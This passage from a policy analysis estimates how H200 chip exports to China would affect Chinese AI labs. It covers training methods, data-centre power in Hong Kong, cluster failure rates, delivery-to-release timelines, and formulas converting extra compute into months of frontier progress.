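| Method | Main shortage it relieves | Value on unrestricted chips |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Arithmetic | Keeps its value, and benefits from fast links |
| Compressed attention memory | Memory and bandwidth | Keeps its value |
| Sparse or fixed-size attention | Arithmetic and memory for long texts | Keeps its value, but needs suitable low-level code |
| 8-bit training | Arithmetic, memory and network | Keeps its value |
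| 4-bit weights | Memory and bandwidth | Needs rework to speed up training |
| Communication scheduling | Network | Falls as links get faster |
| Limits on servers per token | Network | Falls; DeepSeek has dropped them |
| Muon | Arithmetic and training text | Keeps its value, but needs a new layout for larger clusters |

How much a lab must rework depends largely on which chips it gets. The H200 has the H100's processor, so a lab used to H800s could run most of its code on it. Blackwell chips need more tuning, and a lab moving its training from Huawei chips would have to change far more. Moonshot's published code for K3's fixed-size attention runs only on H100-generation or newer chips, but it mostly uses older instructions that work across several generations.

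AI models may also shorten this work. Moonshot reports that late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's optimisation of low-level chip code. Moonshot was promoting K3 at the time, but it also published comparisons in which the model optimised such code on an H200 and on another company's chip.

### Tests at ten times the scale

Muon has passed the largest public test. By the standard approximation, K2 took about 30 times as much training compute as Moonlight, and K3 took more than 200 times as much if Cunningham's estimate is right. Moonshot had to modify Muon both times. For K3, it began optimising each attention head separately.

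Moonshot has also scaled K3's fixed-size attention to a model far more than ten times larger. It introduced the method in October 2025 in Kimi Linear, which has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. K3 has 58 times as many parameters in total and about 35 times as many active ones, yet *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds almost the same arrangement of layers in both, with ordinary attention in roughly one of every four. Moonshot did change one formula, to limit how quickly information can fade from the table. This removed the need for a slow workaround that kept some numbers in Kimi Linear from becoming too large for the chip's number format.

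DeepSeek's methods have been tested at larger scales since V3. V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, and K3, which also uses DeepSeek's compressed memory, took about seven times as much. No Chinese lab in this group has yet reported an 8-bit main training run ten times the size of V3's.

DeepSeek ran into trouble even with a threefold increase in scale. It had trained V3 without going back to an earlier saved version, but V4's error repeatedly jumped during training, and restarting from before a jump didn't prevent the next one. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. They capped the values and let the router choose experts using a slightly older version of the weights. The second remedy makes training about 20% slower, so they switched it on only after a jump. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why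 either remedy works. V4 also introduced a new optimiser and a new attention design, so the greater scale may not have been the cause of the jumps.

An earlier design for passing information between V4's layers often became unstable when DeepSeek stacked many layers. The company fixed this by adding a mathematical constraint, and engineering work kept the extra time to 6.7% of one stage of the training schedule. A lab that had tried the earlier design only in models with few layers might have thought it was reliable.

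Overall, Moonshot found that K3 needs 2.5 times less training compute than K2 to reach the same level of error. codepointer notes that this figure combines changes in architecture, data and training recipe, so it doesn't show how much any single method contributed. The two models came out a year apart. At the eight-month halving time estimated by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 2.8 in a year, so Moonshot's progress was close to the historical average for the whole field. That is a respectable pace for a lab short of chips, but it doesn't suggest that Moonshot has built up unusually good methods.

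V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, has 13 billion active parameters to V3.2's 37 billion, but it beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's own tests of the models before post-training. It trained on 32 trillion tokens, more than V3 did, so its main training run took only about a quarter less compute than V3's, and most of the saving comes when people use the model.

All these tests increased the size of the model or the amount of computing, and neither requires a huge cluster. At V3's speed per chip, a run of K3's estimated size would take about 19 million H800-hours, or 90 days on a cluster of 9,000 H800s. A cluster of 100,000 chips would be 11 times as large as that cluster and almost 50 times as large as V3's. The closest public test of that scale is Meituan's run of a mixture-of-experts model with sparse attention on 50,000 Chinese chips. Meituan split the work in six ways and credits its network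 layout with a 30% rise in throughput, but it gave no utilisation figures, so outsiders cannot tell how well the cluster ran.

DeepSeek trained V4 on at most 94.4 million tokens before each update to the weights. Spread over 2,048 chips, that is about 46,000 tokens per chip, but over 100,000 chips it is fewer than 1,000. The chips must exchange their proposed updates after every batch, and that traffic doesn't shrink with the number of tokens per chip. DeepSeek already halved part of it by sending 16-bit numbers. With so little arithmetic between exchanges, it would be hard, even with good scheduling, to send the rest while the chips are computing. The lab could use larger batches, although beyond some size the extra tokens add little to each step. It could also train a much larger model, or divide the cluster among several runs.

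## How long it takes to turn new chips into a frontier model

Even if a lab's methods work unchanged on a bigger cluster, the lab still has to house the new chips, connect them, find the faulty ones and train a model before it gains anything. The longer this takes, the more progress the first new model has to show to count as a capability jump.

### Delivery and power

President Trump approved H200 exports in December 2025, but the first sizeable deliveries reached mainland China only in August 2026. Nvidia had about 500,000 of the chips in stock by then, but China's National Development and Reform Commission has to approve every purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. Analysts quoted in The Star's *Why China is finally letting AI firms buy the Nvidia H200* (2026) said in early July that Beijing was allowing purchases to "temporarily ease the training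 bottleneck", and ByteDance and Tencent had their chips by mid-August. Delivery from stock therefore takes about a month once Beijing agrees, but the political decision can take much longer.

The chips then need electricity and cooling. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the American company xAI's Colossus supercomputer needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 H100s and H200s, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the equipment around it. At that rate, the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would need about 900 megawatts.

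Mainland China could easily supply that much power. The whole stockpile would use less than 4% of the 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that Everlyn and colleagues mapped there. If a tenth of that capacity is empty, the stockpile would fit more than twice over. But some empty halls may be unsuitable, because AI data centres need far more power in the same space than ordinary server rooms, according to HKU Business School's *The Cost of Soaring Compute Capacity*. A hall with spare electricity might still need new wiring and cooling.

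### Chips that have to stay in Hong Kong

Beijing wants companies to keep most of their licensed H200s in Hong Kong, but the city has too few suitable data centres and too little power to quickly add more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Nvidia was "stuck" with half a million chips*.

Hong Kong aims to double its data-centre capacity to over 1,100 megawatts by 2030, according to China Money Network's *Hong Kong’s Path to Data Center Dominance Faces $2.6 Billion Financing Test* (2026). That implies it has roughly 550 megawatts now, much of it surely in use, while the stockpile alone would need 900. w.media's *Hong Kong poised for AI-driven growth surge* cites the property firm JLL's figure of just over 150 megawatts added between 2022 and 2025. That is enough to run about 100,000 H200s, the number the United States allows one company.

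The main project is a data-centre park at Sandy Ridge, near the border with Shenzhen. *Sandy Ridge site sold*, a government announcement from March 2026, puts the park's expected computing power at 180,000 petaFLOP per second by 2032, 36 times the city's current total. The city therefore has about 5,000 petaFLOP per second now. If the government counted 16-bit operations, that is equivalent to about 5,000 H200s, and a single delivery of 10,000 H200s would triple it. On the same assumption, the finished park would hold about 180,000 H200s. Its planned 220 megawatts of power imply a similar number, so the park could take less than a third of the stockpile.

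In March the developer expected to open the park within 42 months. By September it hoped to open the first part in mid-2027, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港沙嶺數據園區建設爭取明年年中分階段投入運作* (2026). The new date may be optimistic. The developer, the only bidder for the site, was still seeking about $2.6 billion in loans that month, and China Money Network reports that bankers doubted it could repay them.

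Hong Kong's technology secretary, Sun Dong, said the electricity supplier, CLP, had enough generating and grid capacity for all its users, according to RTHK's *Power needs 'forseeable' for supercomputing hub* (2026). CLP says it can support three to four sites the size of Sandy Ridge over the next ten years. That is about as much power as the stockpile would need, but spread over a decade. The environmental group The Green Earth calculates that Sandy Ridge alone would use about 3.8% of the city's electricity.

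A commentary in the South China Morning Post suggests that Hong Kong place much of its computing in neighbouring mainland cities, which have more room. Beijing's import rules currently prevent companies from doing this with most H200s. If Beijing lifted those rules, companies could move the chips within weeks to places that already have the power to run them.

### Large clusters and their faults

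xAI took about four months to turn an empty factory into a working cluster of 100,000 chips, power supply included. A company that puts 10,000 chips into a ready hall might need one month. Much faster growth than that is unusual, even for rich labs. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If DeepSeek received 100,000 H200s, its reported stock would grow sixfold at once.

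The Jerusalem Post reports that most Chinese labs still train on Nvidia chips, so Nvidia's software should cause little delay. Hardware faults are a bigger problem, because the chips in a training run work in sync and a single failure can stop them all.

Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would stop about every 30 minutes. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of failures in a much smaller cluster, gives the same figure. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication software for such clusters, cites a similar estimate for network links alone, with one of 100,000 links failing about every 26 minutes if each link fails once in five years on average.

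Operators have since reduced the failure rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 chips. With eight chips per server, that would mean one interruption every 50 minutes on 100,000 chips. The effect on the length of a run depends on how quickly the operators can restart it:

*share of time spent training = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + time lost per failure)*

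If recovering from each failure took ten minutes, Meta's Llama 3 cluster would train 95% of the time. A cluster of 100,000 chips would train 83% of the time with a failure every 50 minutes and 75% with one every 30, so a run that needs 60 days of uninterrupted training would take 72 or 80 days. These figures depend on software that restarts the run quickly. If each recovery took an hour, the larger cluster would train less than half the time.

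Some Chinese companies have experience with very large training runs, though they are not necessarily the labs with the best models. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network faults, reports that ByteDance kept 9,600 chips training 97% of the time for three months. In earlier work on 12,288 chips, ByteDance achieved 55% utilisation, far above the 30% that Cunningham assumed for Meituan. Meituan has run 50,000 Chinese chips, but DeepSeek disclosed using only 2,048 chips for V3. No Chinese company has described a run on 100,000 Nvidia chips.

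Faults that slow a component down can be worse than outright failures. The other chips have to wait for the slow component, so a single bad link can hold back the whole cluster for thousands of steps before anyone finds it. Some chips also produce wrong results without any warning. In the 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions involving numerical errors to seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. A new cluster will probably need at least two weeks of finding and fixing such faults before a long run is worth starting.

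### Experiments and the final run

The run that produces a released model uses only a small part of a lab's research computing. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research spending with the estimated cost of their final runs:

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
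| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Zhipu (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

Most of the rest went to experiments of various sizes, generating training data, and models that the companies never released. The total grows quickly because a lab has to test many ideas, most of which fail. Ten tests at a tenth of the final run's size use as much computing as the final run.

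The share of its spending that MiniMax put into final runs fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, but Zhipu's share doesn't. Leaving the video models out of MiniMax's final runs lowers its share to about 12%, too. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes the video models' experiments. The table measures cost, and final runs account for a larger share of the arithmetic because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

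At V3's speed per chip, a lab that suddenly gained 10,000 H200s could do a training run of Kimi K3's estimated size in about 80 days. If that run were 9.6 to 22.6% of the project's total computing, the whole project would take all 10,000 chips from about one year to more than two.

The lab doesn't have to wait that long, because it has been experimenting on its old chips. It could start the big run with its best existing recipe as soon as the new cluster works. That is the quickest way to a better model, but it is risky because the lab has tried those methods only in smaller runs. Spending a few months on medium-sized tests first would make the lab less likely to waste its largest run.

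### Four months to more than a year

Adding the stages gives a rough range for the whole process:

| Stage | Fast (months) | Slow (months) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1 | 8 | First H200s, counted from Beijing's change of mind or from Trump's approval |
| Power and cooling | 0 | 0 | Ready hall on the mainland |
| Installation and networking | 1 | 4 | Rough allowance for 10,000 chips; xAI's build |
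| Fault-finding | 0.5 | 1 | Rough allowance |
| Small experiments | 0.5 | 3 | Existing recipe; ten tests at a tenth of the size of a three-month run |
| Main training run | 1 | 3 | Meituan's estimated 33 days; ByteDance's three months |
| Post-training and release | 1 | 3 | Rough allowance |
| **Total** | **5** | **22** | |
| **Total after delivery** | **4** | **14** | |

The allowance for post-training is the least certain. Post-training V3 and extending it to longer texts took only about two and a half days on DeepSeek's whole cluster. But labs now do much more reinforcement learning. They also have to test the model and prepare the data, which Liang expected to remain a problem for up to a year.

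Few shipments would be slow at every stage, and some stages can overlap. For example, a lab can run experiments on the first racks while technicians install the rest. Still, past releases suggest the upper half of the range is realistic for an entirely new model. Moonshot took a year to get from K2 to K3, and DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4.

In Hong Kong, the wait for power adds to the delay. Even on the faster schedule, the first part of Sandy Ridge would open about 18 months after Trump's approval. Adding the slow times for the remaining stages brings the total to 32 months, by which time the H200 would be a very old chip.

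The chips ByteDance and Tencent received in August 2026 went to the mainland. If the companies use them for training, the first models should appear between December 2026 and October 2027.

### Who gets the chips, and for what

Beijing has so far let several companies have about 10,000 H200s each. If it approved 200,000 in total and let one lab have them all, that lab could do a run 20 times the size of K3's in the same 80 days, as long as the larger cluster ran equally well. The same chips divided into lots of 10,000 would allow 20 runs the size of the one Moonshot has already done for K3.

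Customers also compete for the chips, and a successful model attracts more customers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and within days had to stop taking new subscribers. The company said demand had nearly reached its capacity in 48 hours (Shen, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*). It kept serving existing subscribers and promised to admit new ones in batches as it added chips. Many users found K3 noticeably slower than the best American models. A lab in this position has a strong reason to use new chips to serve paying customers, especially if it needs the revenue to fund the next training run.

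Beijing wants to reserve H200s for training, which would have the opposite effect. If officials can enforce this, fewer of the new chips will go to serving customers. But a company can easily switch a chip from training to inference, and Chinese alternatives are still scarce.

The state could pool the chips that are now divided among companies. Taking chips from companies that already use them would be disruptive, and Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned about 80% of AI computing power worldwide in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. New imports are much easier to pool. The National Development and Reform Commission approves each H200 purchase separately, so it could send them all to one lab. It has instead given similar amounts to several companies, which suggests that Beijing cares more about keeping its technology companies competitive, or its chipmakers in business, than about building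 one enormous cluster.

Pooling chips in one lab would make a much bigger model possible, but it would not make that model arrive sooner. The lab would have to install and debug far more chips than it had ever run, and its largest training run would fail more often. If no single site had enough power, the lab could spread the run over several, as Pilz and colleagues expect American companies to do increasingly. But the chips would then have to exchange data over long distances, and communication between chips already limits training.

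### A step or a slope

China's best model improves only when a lab releases a better one, so a jump could look sudden even if the chips arrived slowly. The size of each jump depends on how much computing power one lab controls.

If Beijing allowed in 200,000 H200s over ten months and divided them equally among ten companies, each would get only 20,000. With 4 to 14 months between delivery and release, the resulting models would come out over up to 20 months. A later model would raise China's best level only if it beat the earlier ones. Outside observers would see small, gradual improvements that would be hard to distinguish from the usual succession of Chinese releases.

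If one experienced lab got all 200,000 chips at once, in mainland data centres with power, its models would not improve as a result for at least four months, and quite possibly for a year. China's gap with the frontier might even grow while the lab built and tested its cluster. Then a single release could bring most of the gain. Beijing's decisions in 2026 make a gradual gain much more likely, but Beijing could change those decisions faster than anyone could build a data centre in Hong Kong.

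## How much frontier progress a given number of chips would buy

Selling China 890,000 H200s would add more than 250% to the computing power it is expected to produce in one year, or about a third to everything Chinese companies could already use, including chips they rent abroad. Converting either figure into months of progress also requires knowing which lab gets the chips and how fast the leading labs are adding their own.

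### Estimates of H200 sales

The 890,000 figure is an estimate of the cap in the January 2026 licensing rule. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) starts from an estimated two million H200s sold worldwide, 85% of them to American customers. The cap on H200s is half of the American purchases, or 850,000, and a comparable AMD chip adds the equivalent of about 40,000 more.

| Source | H200s sold to China | Compared with | Result |
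|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | As many as China would pay for | US share of chips made in 2026 | US advantage falls from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times |
| McGuire | 3 million in 2026 | China's own production | More than China could make in a year until 2028 or 2029 |
| IAPS | 890,000 | China's projected 2026 baseline | Rise of over 250% |
| CNAS | 890,000 | China's 2026 production | More than twice as much |

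None of these results compares the new chips with China's total stock. The percentages also depend on how many chips China makes for itself. If 890,000 H200s are a rise of over 250%, the baseline is below about 356,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS used a baseline of 390,000, the average of two forecasts. Epoch AI's later forecast for Huawei implies national production of about 1.1 million, which would make the rise about 80%.

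McGuire assumes that Nvidia would sell China three million H200s, which he defends as only about 9% of the computing power Nvidia would produce in 2026. Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue. But Chinese companies had reportedly ordered just over two million H200s by January, at about $27,000 each, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). At that price, three million would cost $81 billion, far more than Huang's $50 billion estimate of China's AI market.

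In its December 2025 estimate, the Institute for Progress treated money as the limit on China's chip purchases. It assumed that China would spend as much on H200s as it would have spent on Blackwell chips, with up to $15 billion in state subsidies, and would get 70% as much training performance per dollar. The range from 21 to 49 comes from the number format. A B300 is three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, and the institute counted about 70% of new American computing power as able to benefit. Tripling that 70% raises the American total 2.4-fold, which increases the advantage from 21 to about 50. With unrestricted H200 sales, the advantage is 1.3 (1.2 in the report's summary) to 4.0 in 8-bit terms and 2.1 to 6.7 in 4-bit terms. The 8-bit figures are the better guide to training as long as labs don't train with 4-bit arithmetic.

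The institute included some smuggled Blackwells in the scenarios with sales but no smuggling in the scenario without sales, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the exports. Its earlier Blackwell study put the American advantage at about twelvefold if smuggling continued at its 2024 rate. With that baseline, the scenarios with the fewest H200 sales would raise China's new computing power relative to America's two- to threefold, instead of five- to sevenfold.

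All these scenarios involve far more chips than the roughly 60,000 to 100,000 that Nvidia appears to have sold.

### What China already had

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source of chips and arrives at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

- 1,026,000 rented from data centres abroad
- 904,000 made by Chinese companies
- 460,000 bought legally from foreign companies
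- 452,000 smuggled

The rented chips are the least certain part of the total, because that estimate depends on reports about a limited number of data centres and a multiplier for undiscovered ones. Without rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million, close to the 2 million that Epoch AI's smuggling study implies. Narrower definitions give much smaller numbers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* says Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, while ChinaTalk's total is about an eighth.

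In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated China's chip stock from the work its AI systems do. He calculated that serving users keeps the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running at all times. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so China needs 431,000 of them. Corvino added 128,000 for training and divided the sum by 20%, his guess for the share of all Chinese chips working at any moment. The result is 2.8 million, compared with the first total, which the article rounds to 2.7 million.

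The match with the first estimate adds little confidence, because the total would be 5.6 million if the share were 10% and 1.9 million if it were 30%. Corvino also seems to have counted idle time twice, because the number he divided by 20% already includes idle chips. His figures imply that only about 270,000 H100-equivalents are working at any moment, and dividing that number by 20% would give a total of about 1.4 million.

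Adding 890,000 H200s to the 2.8 million multiplies China's computing power by 1.3, or by 1.4 if only the 2 million inside China are counted. Three million H200s plus a year of domestic production would roughly triple the stock inside China, but the world's stock of AI computing power also tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

### From chips to months

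Suppose the effective compute of the leading labs grows by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years it has grown by a factor of *gᵗ*. A lab whose effective compute rises *k*-fold has therefore made as much progress as the frontier makes in the time it takes *gᵗ* to reach *k*:

*months of frontier progress = 12 × ln k ÷ ln g*

Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months means that algorithmic efficiency rises about 2.8-fold a year. Multiplying this by McGuire's 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute gives a *g* of about 12. A 1.4-fold rise in effective compute is then worth 1.6 months of frontier progress, a threefold rise about five months, and a tenfold rise about eleven. Each doubling is worth a little over three months, whether a lab goes from 10,000 chips to 20,000 or from 100,000 to 200,000.

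The formula assumes that training runs grow in proportion to the number of chips, that the lab has enough good data for the larger runs, and that its methods save the same share of compute at any scale.

Newer estimates put *g* higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more:

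- *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates threefold a year from the falling price of running open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This measures efficiency in use, which may improve at a different rate from efficiency in training.
- Eli, in *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, estimates 6.3-fold, alongside 4.5-fold growth in training compute.
- Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses tenfold once post-training is included, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.
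- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measures how quickly later models reach an existing level of performance with less training compute.

The table combines each estimate of algorithmic progress with fivefold growth in training compute, except for the first row and Eli's, which use their own growth rates.

| Algorithmic progress per year | *g* | Months from a 1.4-fold rise | Months from a 3-fold rise | Months from a 10-fold rise |
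|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 12 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 11.1 |
| 2-fold (Ho, low end) | 10 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 12.0 |
| 3-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | 15 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| 6.3-fold (Eli) | 28 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 8.3 |
| 10-fold (Ho, best guess) | 50 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 7.1 |
| 50-fold (Ho, high end) | 250 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 300 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 4.8 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, a thirtyfold difference in *g* changes the answer only about 2.5-fold. Values between 15 and 50 seem most reasonable, since many recent gains came from post-training, which the older estimate leaves out. At those values, a threefold rise would yield three and a half to five months of progress, and a tenfold rise seven to ten. A given number of chips yields fewer months of progress when algorithms improve faster.

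Large sales to China might also slow the frontier. The Institute for Progress calculates that the memory in 100,000 new H200s would be enough for about 75,000 B200s, so American customers could lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. Nvidia had an estimated 950,000 unsold H200s in stock in March 2026, so selling 890,000 of them would take little computing power from Americans. To sell three million, Nvidia would have to make about two million new ones, and American buyers would lose about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 15% of Nvidia's 2026 output. Even if every leading lab had 15% less computing power, the frontier would fall back by less than a month at a *g* of 12.

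### How quickly the gain would wear off

A delivery of chips gives a lab a one-time gain, while the leading labs add computing power all the time. If the lab's methods improve as fast as theirs but it gets no more chips, the gap grows only because their training compute does. The lab is back where it started after

*12 × ln k ÷ ln c*

months, where *c* is the yearly growth in the leaders' training compute. Algorithmic progress cancels out because both sides benefit from it equally.

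If computing power at the frontier grows fivefold a year, that growth offsets a 1.4-fold rise in a lab's computing power in two and a half months, a threefold rise in eight months and a tenfold rise in 17 months. A lab needs about 4 to 14 months after delivery to release a model trained on its new chips. A 1.4-fold rise would therefore be offset before the model came out and could not cause a capability jump. A threefold rise could cause one only if the lab released the model within eight months. A tenfold rise could cause one even if the release took 14 months, but the lab would have only about three months to spare.

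The frontier may be growing more slowly now. CNAS estimates that America's total computing power has historically tripled each year. If training runs grew at that rate, a threefold rise in computing power would match one year of frontier growth, and a tenfold rise would match just over two.

Chips that don't produce a jump can still be very valuable to China because they can keep its labs from falling as far behind. If leading training runs grew fivefold and algorithms improved threefold each year, a lab with no new chips would fall behind by about seven months a year, even if its algorithms kept pace.

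The leading American data centres are growing quickly. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would have matched xAI's Colossus 2 in March 2026. By November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so even 890,000 H200s in one place would have had only about 60% of its computing power. McGuire imagined four Chinese companies getting 750,000 chips each, which is nearly three times as many as the largest data centre had in late 2025 but only half as many as the largest had a year later.

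### One lab or the whole country

The best model comes from a single lab, so the national total can be a poor guide to the size of a jump. The table applies the formula to several possible deliveries.

| Delivery | Starting point (H100-equivalents) | Rise in computing power | Months at *g* = 12 | Months at *g* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 890,000 H200s | 2.8 million, all China can use | 1.3-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
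| 890,000 H200s | 2 million, inside China | 1.4-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 3 million H200s | 2 million, inside China | 2.5-fold | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| 890,000 H200s | 128,000, used for training | 8-fold | 10 | 6.4 |
| 200,000 H200s | 20,000, DeepSeek's reported stock | 11-fold | 11.6 | 7.4 |

A given delivery would produce far more progress if labs used all of it for training. The eightfold rise is probably an overestimate, though, because Corvino based his training estimate on DeepSeek-V3, which took about a seventh as much compute to train as Kimi K3. Chinese labs probably now use considerably more than 128,000 H100-equivalents for training.

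The DeepSeek example assumes that one company would get all 200,000 H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to approve. At $27,000 each, the chips alone would cost $5.4 billion, most of the $7 billion DeepSeek had just raised. But 200,000 is less than a quarter of the 890,000 that Washington might have licensed. A delivery concentrated in one company can therefore produce a much larger jump than several times as many chips spread across many companies.

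DeepSeek would still have less computing power than its American rivals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, four times as many as a year earlier, and used about half of them for research and training. CNAS thought 890,000 H200s would nearly match OpenAI's total and be enough to train models at or beyond the American frontier. By Epoch AI's estimate, they would match only about half of that total. That could still equal what OpenAI used for research and training, if a single Chinese lab had all the chips and used none of them to serve customers.

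### Chips for running models

The formula doesn't apply to chips used to run models for users. The value of those chips depends largely on memory bandwidth, and twice as many chips can run about twice as many copies of a model.

China's roughly 1.5 million H20s make up only 8% of ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but they are worth about 1.8 million H100s when measured by memory bandwidth. Before the H20 went into mass production, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported that it would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* also gives it a 20% advantage in peak speed, and 25% less delay between tokens when a chip serves few users at once. The 20% figure is plausible because the H20 reads its memory 19% faster than the H100 does.

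The H20's advantage applies only while a model is writing. The model first has to process the user's text, a step called prefill, which depends mostly on arithmetic speed. An H20 would therefore be much slower than an H100 at tasks such as reading a long document and answering in one sentence.

Counting H200s in H100-equivalents understates how much they would add to inference, because they read memory 43% faster than H100s. Nvidia has advertised its newer GB200 as 30 times better than the H200 at inference. The Institute for Progress divides that figure by 2 for the number format, by 3.5 for networking and by 2.5 for price, which leaves the GB200 about 1.7 times better per dollar. An H200 can store a model's weights in 4 bits even though it calculates in 8, so it gets much of the benefit of the 4-bit format. But the networking correction depends on Chinese buyers being able to link H200s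 in larger groups than Nvidia now supports. If they couldn't, large mixture-of-experts models, which include the best Chinese models, would cost them 2.5 to 5 times as much to run at normal speed as they would on Blackwell chips such as the GB200.

The number of users that new chips could serve depends on what those users do. IAPS calculates that 100,000 H200s could theoretically let DeepSeek serve over 800 million users a month. Corvino assumes that an H100 produces about 0.8 million tokens an hour. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce 1.9 trillion tokens a day, or 2,400 for each of the 800 million users, which is enough for a few short questions. An AI agent that wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock would use as many tokens as 1,800 of these users, and the chips could run about 440,000 such agents. H200s would produce tokens faster than H100s, but agents that work with long texts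 would need more computing per token.

### More AI workers and faster research

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that the number of AI workers a country can run matters more than whether its best model matches a rival's. A country with fewer chips can still concentrate enough of them in one training run to produce a competitive model. But with ten times as much computing power, the United States could run roughly ten times as many AI workers in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research.

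On this view, a delivery that raised China's inference computing by 40% would give it 40% more AI workers, even though a 40% rise in training compute would add less than two months of progress. The economic effect could be smaller, because companies have to find useful work for the extra copies. RAND also treats copies of Chinese and American models as equally good, but Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. A weaker model may fail at tasks a stronger one can finish, however many copies a company runs.

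Extra copies of a model could eventually produce a better one if they work on AI research. They can write code, run experiments and look for mistakes, while the same chips generate training data and attempts for reinforcement learning. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the leading labs' gains from using AI this way were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. By October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, guessed that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, according to Globaia. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 times or as high as three times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI help and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

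If better inference hardware let a Chinese lab make two years' worth of algorithmic progress in one (an 8-fold gain instead of 2.8-fold), the lab would gain about five extra months of frontier progress over that year, at a *g* of 12. Tripling its training compute would give it the same gain, but the gain from faster algorithmic progress would build up gradually. Nobody knows how many extra copies of its models the lab would have to run to double its rate of algorithmic progress.

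The leading labs are speeding up their research too. If the whole frontier moved twice as fast, *g* would rise from 12 to 144, and tripling a lab's computing power would advance it by less than three months of frontier progress instead of five.

Automated AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Epoch AI argues that even with such researchers, fast algorithmic progress may be difficult without larger training runs, though it calls the evidence shaky. H20s are therefore less useful for research than for serving customers, because they could run a huge number of automated researchers but would be slow at the experiments those researchers would want to run.

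## What happened when developers suddenly gained or lost computing power

No restricted state has yet received a very large legal delivery of advanced chips. The closest cases among companies are xAI, which built a huge cluster in months, and Meta, which fell behind despite having plenty of chips. The closest cases among states are the Gulf states, which won approvals for American chips in 2025, and China during the smuggling surge that same year. Chinese labs have also faced a loss of computing power since November 2026, because the United States has restricted the chips they rent abroad.

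Most of these cases can be compared on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the index since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch measures a gap as the time since the leader first scored more than one point above the follower's score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 when it was released on 16 July 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score by more than a point on 5 March, so K3 was 4.4 months behind. The tables below apply the same method to the scores Epoch had published by September 2026.

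### xAI's first large cluster

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, grew faster than any restricted developer has. Epoch AI's data on large data centres put its Colossus 1 site at 25,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August 2024, 100,000 on 2 September and 200,000 in mid-February 2025.

| Model | Released | Score | Months behind the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 (December version) | December 2024 | 130.8 | 3.0 |
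| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 139.1 | 2.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 152.1 | 2.2 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 153.9 | 6.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 156.2 | 5.3 |

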